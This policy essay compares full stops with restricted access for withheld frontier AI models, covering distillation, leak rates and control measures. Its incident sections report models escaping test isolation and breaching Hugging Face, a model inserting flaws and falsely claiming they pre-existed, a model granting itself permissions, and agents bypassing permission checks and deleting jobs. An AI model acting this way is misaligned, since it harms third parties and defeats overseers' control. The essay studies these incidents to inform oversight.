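Once some organisations have a restricted model, others want it too. Axios reported that by early June Anthropic had widened access to more than 200 companies and governments. Security concerns add to the commercial pressure for wider access. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported complaints that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage.

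Investors may also object when a company dwells on the dangers of its product. The Axios article *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cites a report by The Information that some Anthropic investors wanted Dario Amodei to tone down his warnings. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible.

In 2026, the holds with the most paying users lasted the longest. If paying users made companies end holds early, those holds should have been the shortest.

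| Model | Outside users during the hold | Time until general release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | No customers | 27 days |
| Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, later more than 200 | 63 days, until Anthropic released Fable 5 |

Three cases are too few to settle the question, especially as the government asked for the GPT-5.6 hold and OpenAI was keen to end it. But interim access may relieve the pressure to end a hold as well as create it. A company that is already earning money from its model, and has served the customers with the strongest claims to access, can more easily keep everyone else waiting.

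Paying users probably matter more when a company has to withdraw a model. OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in October without disrupting anybody's work. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it disrupted customers who had started to rely on them, and one sued the government. A company that expects this reaction may require stronger evidence to withdraw a model than to hold it back before release.

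Commercial pressure could also explain why Anthropic quickly changed its mind about whether its safeguards were ready for Fable 5, but the change would have looked the same from outside if the company had simply finished work on the safeguards.

### Can someone copy the ability from the answers?

A competitor can use distillation to copy a model's abilities from its answers, without access to the weights. Developers often distil their own models legitimately, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes covert distillation campaigns by seven laboratories based in China since February.

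The largest campaign came from operators affiliated with Alibaba, who used thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Its August Risk Report counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the copy becomes significantly better at a high-risk skill such as hacking. If each exchange counts as one transcript, the campaign collected that many about every five minutes at its peak.

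All seven laboratories targeted models that anyone could buy. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. It did record one case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, presumably the public model, Fable. Anthropic may have missed some attempts, but this is the best available evidence that restricting access to known organisations protects against copying.

Restricting access probably works against copying on this scale because such copying depends on hiding among other customers. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's operators moved to another. They could not do that if only approved organisations had access. But a dishonest partner would be harder to catch. Fifty partners would need only 200 transcripts each to reach 10,000 together, and a security team could produce 200 in ordinary work. A large partner could easily produce 10,000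 alone.

Capability gating gives weaker protection against copying. Anthropic's experiments showed that a model trained on another model's answers can gain dangerous cyber or biological abilities even when those answers barely mention the subjects, because it picks up the original's general reasoning. A filter that blocked every question about viruses would still let through many answers that could help a copy gain dangerous biological abilities.

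Anthropic tries to make Fable's answers less useful for training other models by summarising its reasoning and paraphrasing some of the comments it makes between steps. In tests, models trained on the altered answers gained clearly less in coding and cybersecurity, but the results for biology were mixed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people trying to get around them.

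Anthropic acknowledges that blocking these routes also makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. Its protections are meant to stop criminal gangs and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or government hackers with new zero-days. A long hold therefore best protects a uniquely capable model from copying if nobody can steal the weights, and Anthropic does not claim that they are impossible to steal.

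### How long did the lead last?

Defenders' head start lasts only until attackers have a comparable model. In April, Anthropic expected many companies to have one within 6 to 12 months. It is still uncertain how long Mythos Preview's lead lasted, because the available evidence is a poor substitute for testing the models side by side.

OpenAI may have been the first to catch up. An Axios source called GPT-5.6 "Mythos-like", and its preview began 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the source was right, Anthropic's lead lasted less than three months. But this was one person's description, and Sol failed to complete a browser attack in OpenAI's tests, which is evidence against it.

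Attackers would benefit more from a model they could run without anyone's filters. In August, ai.rud.is gave GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, as an example of an already widely available model that was as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, the lead over such models lasted about four months at most. But the claim was a personal opinion, and ai.rud.is cited no test.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which has compared open-weight and closed models on long simulated cyberattacks, could supply a better answer. The lead that matters for misuse would end when an open-weight model completed the same simulations as Mythos Preview with the same tools and computing budget. A closed rival would only partly end that lead, because its developer could also restrict access.

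Even the longest of Anthropic's estimates looks short compared with the time repairs would take. At the rate maintainers patched open-source flaws from late May to early November, they would need nearly four years to clear the known backlog. Some of that backlog is false alarms, but a few extra months of exclusive access would not have given maintainers enough time to fix the rest.

### The Hugging Face breach

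Internal deployment is a form of interim access, though companies rarely describe it that way. A developer's staff are usually the first people to use a model during a hold, and often use it the longest. Anthropic's employees had used an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it was withholding the model. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had developed a model more capable than Mythos 5.

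The Hugging Face breach shows why this matters. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off so the results would reflect their full ability. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but on 8 July they got past the controls and went looking for material that would help them with the test. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they inferred that it might hold the answers.

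OpenAI identified two models. An internal research prototype, which the company never intended to release, did most of it. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on general sale on 9 July, the day after the models reached the internet. The copy of Sol in the test ran without the filters included in the version customers got.

The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained passwords or similar credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

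OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In May, one of its teams saw a model communicating with others in an unexpected way and models reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. On 5 July, staff discovered that models had taken over an internal service and shut it down. Testing resumed two days later, and the models were back on the internet the day after that. OpenAI did not notice the activity that led it to the Hugging Face breach until 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended.

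The model's training may have contributed. In one training run, models increasingly learned to look for weaknesses in their environment when the proper tools were missing or broken, and they sometimes earned rewards when this worked.

OpenAI had no plan to release the prototype, which for customers amounted to the strictest possible hold, but this did not protect Hugging Face. If the danger is what a model might do by itself, a ban on outside users protects the public only if the developer also controls what the model can reach during training and testing.

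### What changed after the breach

OpenAI (2026) deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it. It also admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme so that Hugging Face could use OpenAI's models to improve its defences. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

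In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, links the wave of incidents to a push in Congress for an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

Besides the isolation and monitoring it introduced around the time of the Astra hold, OpenAI promised several changes to how it handles models that only its staff use:

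- It will test alignment throughout a model's life, including in models that it never releases.
- It is setting thresholds for when bad behaviour during training requires immediate containment and when staff can fix the problem before the next run.
- It is building tools that let staff stop every test of a particular kind at once, and a system that will end a test if nobody answers an alarm.
- It will specify who can pause work, who can isolate a system and who must approve a restart.

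The last change most directly addresses the mistake of 27 June, when somebody saw the alarm and let the test continue. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and the alert would have helped only if the team had acted on it.

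Other companies had similar failures. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 and an internal research model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Meta disclosed a breach that began with a similar error by an outside testing company. Outside testers are the one group that still has access under a full stop, so their security matters as much as the developer's. Partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before running its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

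Ordinary internal work can go wrong too. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learnt of the problem only because of the deletion. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot check because its monitoring records included neither the employee's use nor the agents' work.

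### What limited use can add

Supporters of interim access can reply that a full stop prevents useful work along with the harm, and Mozilla's work on Firefox is the clearest example. Under a full stop, Anthropic could still have scanned open-source code like Firefox's and reported what it found, as it did for other projects. But Mozilla's engineers already had the tools and knowledge to fix the problems found. For closed software such as Windows, Microsoft would have had to give Anthropic its source code or do without the model's help.

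A developer also learns things from real use that tests miss. Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or API key against that same customer. It caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests over time. A test that sends the model harmful requests one at a time would not have revealed the pattern. If the purpose of a hold is to build better monitoring, some outside use can therefore shorten the hold.

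Delangue goes further and argues that AI safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company, Hugging Face, is in the business of sharing AI models, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but its experience gives the argument some weight. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and was already investigating with its own open-source models when OpenAI got in touch. It got access to OpenAI's restricted models only after those models had attacked it.

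This reply justifies giving the model to people who will repair things or whose use the developer will study. It doesn't justify giving it to other customers or using it internally for ordinary product work, which produces neither repairs for the public nor evidence about outside users.

### Conditions that preserve a hold's purpose

Interim access should expire on a set date unless somebody decides to renew it. Otherwise a temporary exception can become permanent without anyone judging it safe. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days of launching Glasswing, and that deadline would have been a natural date for deciding on renewal. General release should not have a fixed date, because customers could hold the company to it whether or not the safeguards were ready.

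The developer should log all use, including use by staff and contractors. It should keep the logs separate from the filters, so that an error like the one in Anthropic's biology filters cannot disable both. Someone with the authority to stop the work has to read the alerts.

A cap on access should limit the total number of people as well as the number of organisations. Anthropic now limits each organisation with its highest level of access to 25 people, which is sensible, but 200 such organisations could still have 5,000 users between them. If each person poses a one in 1,000 risk of a leak, as assumed earlier, a leak would be almost certain. With a cap on the total, a developer that wants to add a large new partner may have to remove someone else.

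The developer also has to be able to revoke access, which means keeping the model on servers it controls and knowing every route to it. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. But *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, while the EU agency ENISA lost its access. The government's order named only the two newer models and targeted foreign users, which may explain the difference, but who kept access had little to do with how dangerous each user or model was. The contractors in the April break-in did not go through Anthropic's normal production API, so turning it off might not have stopped them. A developer could find such gaps by practising a complete shutdown before it needs one.

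Finally, a period of interim use without incidents should not lead automatically to wider release, or to a more capable model for the same users. Anthropic let Glasswing partners move from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 as soon as it launched. The partners were as trustworthy as before, but that is not evidence of how a new model will behave. Each wider release or move to a new model should require a separate decision, based on tests of that model and its safeguards.

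These conditions limit who uses a model, how much and for how long. They do not stop a model that breaks out during an authorised test, so a developer worried about this also needs to isolate the model from the internet and have someone on duty who can stop the run.

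## When is a full stop better than restricted access?

A full stop is better when one leak could do enormous, irreversible harm and few outsiders need the dangerous ability. Restricted access is better when vetted users can fix exploitable weaknesses before attackers get a similar model. Neither option does much about dangers that arise inside the developer unless the hold also restricts what staff do with the model.

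### The case for a full stop

Supporters of a full stop first point to the limits of testing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. It gives the example of a system that reliably explained how to build bombs when users asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. A developer that gives vetted users access may therefore be underestimating the danger.

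Good results can also mislead. *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who objected when Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model. Soares argued that the company had only superficially trained away the model's visible strategic thinking about unwanted actions, and had lost a warning sign as a result.

Uncertainty matters more when nobody can undo the harm. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, list human extinction among the risks of building superintelligence too early. They propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous advances in capability while people keep using today's safe systems. This goes much further than withholding one model, but the same reasoning applies, because a developer can learn from a mistake only if people survive it and can repair the damage.

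A full stop is also easier to enforce. If testers are the only outsiders allowed to use the model, access for anyone else outside the company is a violation. With restricted access, the developer can always argue for adding one more partner.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, distrusts even strict rules if a company can rewrite them. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, he wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that their policy bound the company. He regards the later rewrite of that policy as a broken promise, and wants campaigners to press for laws that limit AI development directly. His argument supports a full stop imposed by a government much more strongly than one promised by a company.

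The last argument for a full stop is that a company will finish its safeguards sooner if it cannot sell the model until they work. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy and opposes binding a company to pause unilaterally. He believes the old policy made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized better classifiers because of it, and busy teams across the company cooperated.

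The next level of safeguards did not have the same effect. It seemed to require protection against state hackers. Karnofsky thought this was impossible in the time available without a pause that might last years. Staff could try measures that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. A full stop therefore motivates people only if they think they can meet the conditions for ending it.

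Habryka also doubted that the first effort had achieved much, estimating that anyone could jailbreak a model for a particular question in about ten hours. Another commenter pointed out that his example concerned a chemical weapon, which those safeguards did not cover at the time. A researcher behind the example agreed, and added that a later bypass for biology, which Anthropic then fixed, had taken about 40 hours. The rule seems to have produced better protection, but not enough to stop a determined expert.

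### The case for restricted access

Supporters of restricted access reply that attackers will not wait for defenders. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks defenders must adopt AI at least as quickly as their adversaries. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) adds that the danger depends on the user as well as the model, so checking users can make the same capability safer.

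In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) supported giving trusted teams extra time. He quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, who said AI-written bug reports had changed from obvious nonsense to real findings about a month earlier. Most people sending such reports did not have Mythos Preview, so withholding it would not have stopped the reports.

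The best evidence that access helps defenders comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which compares large firms in Project Glasswing with Chinese technology firms that could not join. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. Outside researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code found fewer flaws there and moved to other companies' software, so those companies probably benefited too.

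Mosk also found that the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. The share fell because the firms disclosed more flaws while the number exploited stayed the same, so the drop does not show that users became safer. The result does show that the extra disclosures did not lead to more exploitation. Some of the extra flaws might have become targets later, but Mosk could not observe that, or whether users installed the fixes.

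*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model of attackers and defenders racing over the same flaws. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker only needs a working exploit. Giving both sides a better AI model speeds them both up, but the attacker still has fewer steps. The attacker keeps that advantage if neither side gets the model. Giving it to defenders first gives them a lead in capability.

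For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculated that the best head start was about 168 days. In their model, this lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. They warn against treating 168 days as precise, and their estimates of the two AI models' abilities came from a panel of AI-simulated experts. More importantly here, they assume that attackers never get early access through a leak, and without leaks, restricted access will usually beat a full stop.

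Restricted access also helps developers learn. Anthropic planned to use its findings from Mythos Preview to improve later releases and their safeguards, and OpenAI says it learns most by releasing systems carefully and improving them. A full stop would limit both companies to what staff and testers can find.

Karnofsky's main argument is that some companies close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity, and that the pause would help them raise money and recruit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes conditions under which this need not happen. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and both want to avoid a disaster. When the firms are level with each other, both pause unless they are too far ahead of safety research, in which case both race.

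Karnofsky thinks real competitors don't have enough of a shared interest in waiting. Even if he is right, this is mainly an argument against stopping development. A company can refuse to sell a model for a month and keep working on the next one. It loses revenue and feedback, but not necessarily its technical lead.

### Do costly pauses discourage companies from declaring a crossing?

Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models were below the higher thresholds. Declaring that a model had crossed one could have forced the company to pause alone, which he thought would hurt it badly and do the public little good. He does not think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

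Commercial pressure is most dangerous when the evidence is unclear, as it was for Anthropic on chemical and biological weapons. If a company cannot show whether a risk is low or high, it can honestly defend either finding, so it may choose the one that costs it less money.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is evidence against the claim that an expensive rule keeps developers from disclosing problems. OpenAI made its early doubts about the model public even though they meant delaying its release. Its disclosure of the later Critical finding is weaker evidence, because by then disclosure cost the company little. The Hugging Face breach had also made it riskier to hide a problem. Because this is one company's decision under those conditions, it shows only that such a rule does not always keep developers quiet.

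Restricted access reduces the pressure not to declare a crossing, because the company can still serve some customers afterward. But it may also tempt a company to exaggerate a danger, because calling a model too dangerous to release is, as Willison notes, a good way to build buzz. Income from a few large customers may also make it less urgent to finish the safeguards that everyone else is waiting for.

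A company can also argue that a limited release does not count as a release. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* makes this complaint about Project Glasswing. Anthropic's policy required it to discuss the risks of a significantly more capable model when it deployed the model publicly, but the launch partners had Mythos Preview weeks before Anthropic appears to have considered that requirement to apply. The post argues that no principled definition of public deployment would include the 40 or so additional organisations but leave out the launch partners.

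Karnofsky's claim is therefore a good reason not to let a company decide whether its own model triggers a pause, but a weaker reason to abandon mandatory pauses. Outside testers could decide whether a model may have crossed a threshold, and the rule could require a short hold as soon as they have serious doubts. The company would then gain less by avoiding a formal finding. Restricted access needs a similar check, with someone outside the company deciding who counts as an approved user and when the duties that come with a release begin.

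### A break-even leak rate

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to give vetted security teams access to a model during a hold of T weeks. The teams' repairs prevent damage worth B each week. Giving them access also adds a chance, p, each week that it leaks to someone else, and an average leak causes harm H. We define p as only the added risk because a model can also leak during a full stop.

Over a hold of length T, restricted access gives a total benefit of T × B, where B is the benefit per unit of time. The expected harm is T × p × H, where p is the leak rate and H is the harm from one leak. A full stop is better when p is above B/H, the break-even leak rate. T cancels out, so the length of the hold matters only if B, p or H changes over time.

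The numbers in this example are invented. A hold lasts ten weeks, repairs made through restricted access prevent $20 million of damage a week, and an average leak causes $2 billion of harm. The break-even leak rate is $20 million divided by $2 billion, or 1% a week, at which the benefit and the expected harm over ten weeks are both $200 million. Restricted access is better than a full stop by $100 million if the leak rate is 0.5% a week, but worse by $200 million if it is 2%.

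| Invented situation | Weekly benefit | Harm from a leak | Break-even leak rate per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $20 million | $2 billion | 1% |
| A rival's similar model helps attackers a lot and defenders somewhat | $10 million | $400 million | 2.5% |
| A rival's similar model gives defenders nearly everything they need | $2 million | $400 million | 0.5% |
| Slow repairs deliver only a quarter of the benefit | $5 million | $2 billion | 0.25% |

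A rival's release can strengthen the case for a full stop, though people often cite it as a reason to loosen a hold. The release reduces the additional harm a leak would cause, but it also reduces the benefit of restricted access if defenders can use the rival's model. The break-even leak rate rises only if the harm falls by a larger proportion than the benefit.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) explains that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar ability, so the delay needs to be estimated separately for attackers and defenders. A government's hackers might steal the model or copy it from its answers while a small hospital's security team has to wait, in which case the hold delays defenders more than attackers.

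Slow repairs weaken the case for access more simply, by delaying the benefit. Commey gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders put a protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the public release:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the length of the defenders' head start, μ is one divided by their average repair time, and λ is one divided by the average time attackers need. The formula assumes that the two times are independent and that each side's chance of finishing stays the same from week to week.

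Landolt and colleagues use an average repair time of 63 days, or nine weeks. If attackers need 26 weeks on average and the head start lasts nine weeks, the formula gives defenders a 55% chance of finishing in time. If repairs also average 26 weeks, the chance falls to 25%. A longer head start would raise it, but never above 50%, because attackers would be as likely as defenders to finish first.

The average harm from a leak is the hardest number to estimate. It depends on who gets in, and that alone could decide whether a full stop is better than restricted access. Outsiders reached Mythos Preview once during its nine weeks of restricted access, a rate of about 11% a week. This is far above every break-even rate in the table, but the leak did no known harm. If only one leak in 20 reached somebody who would cause $2 billion of damage, the average harm would be $100 million and the break-even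 rate in the starting case would be 20%, which is higher than the 11% observed.

### Four risks

The same hold can suit one danger and fail against another.

| Risk | What vetting users achieves | What suits the risk best |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | It keeps out many attackers while defenders make repairs | Restricted access, if repairs are quick |
| Biological weapons | It keeps out most novices, but one failure may be too many | A full stop on the most dangerous biology, with other abilities available |
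| Harmful action by the model itself | Very little, because an honest user can set it off | Limits on what the model can reach, whoever is using it |
| Automated AI research | Nothing, if the developer is the main user | Limits on internal use and further training |

In cybersecurity, the weekly benefit of restricted access is high because many defenders need the same ability that attackers want, and vetting helps to tell them apart. A successful attack can do great damage, but at least some of it is reversible because people can often restore systems and fix the vulnerability afterwards.

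Vetting helps less with biological weapons. It can exclude a novice with no laboratory or employer, but not a skilled insider at a respectable institute. Fewer people need the most dangerous abilities, and a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a browser update. Suppose, again with invented figures, that access prevents $2 million of harm a week and an average leak causes $200 billion. Access then prevents more harm than it causes only if the chance of a leak is below one in 100,000 a week, and no developer could show that its own was that low.

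A developer can make separate decisions about a model's cyber and biological abilities. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving powerful models to trusted "keystone defenders", organisations that protect much of the digital world, while possibly limiting skills they do not need, such as biology. A cyber team would then get restricted access to the model while its dangerous biological abilities remained under a full stop.

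Vetting users does little to prevent harm that the model causes by itself. *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, collects examples from tests of Mythos Preview. In one, researchers asked the model to find flaws in a program, and it inserted some and claimed they were already there. In another, it added code to a file to give itself permissions it lacked.

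Vetting could even increase this danger, because the most trusted organisations often run the most important systems. A model that exceeds its instructions at a cloud provider can do more damage than one on a hobbyist's laptop. A full stop avoids that exposure, but the developer and its testers still face some risk. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found models acting beyond the intended limits of their tests.

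The risk from automated AI research is that models will help develop more capable models faster than people can make them safe. A hold that applies only to outside users may increase this risk, because the developer keeps its best research tool to itself and can use computers that would have served customers to build the next model. Outsiders also have less chance to notice what the model can do. While the public waited for Mythos Preview, Anthropic was using it heavily for coding and generating data.

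Under restricted access, or a full stop that allows internal use, a developer can still use its model to help build more capable ones. Withholding the model from everyone else may therefore look cautious while the developer speeds up its own AI development. For this reason, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build models above a given capability, rather than when they release them.

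### What would change each side's mind?

Better models of the decision will not settle it without better facts. Commey compared four policies, from permanent controlled access to publishing a model's weights with few restrictions, under 2,048 sets of assumptions, and each policy was best under some of them. Permanent controlled access was best in 2.5% of the cases with the least casual misuse and 38.2% of those with the most.

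Supporters of a full stop have good reason to accept restricted access if tests become reliable enough to rule out particular dangers, or if leaks prove rare and harmless over a period of years. They should also be more willing to accept it in cybersecurity if attackers can already download an equally capable model, because withholding another would mostly delay defenders.

Supporters of restricted access should reconsider if a leak leads to a major attack, or if vetted users keep finding flaws that nobody repairs. Mosk's figures on faster discovery would be much stronger evidence for restricted access if someone showed that users had installed the fixes and that successful attacks had fallen.

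The two sides disagree most about rivals, and evidence on whether a halt can be verified could change either side's position. Karnofsky wrote that a slowdown might be a good idea for Anthropic if it could be sure the rest of the industry would behave similarly. Scher and colleagues make verification a central part of their proposed agreement because the parties do not trust each other. Karnofsky's main objection would be much weaker if inspectors could reliably detect a company that kept training in secret. Without reliable detection, a halt would restrain only the developers willing to obey it.
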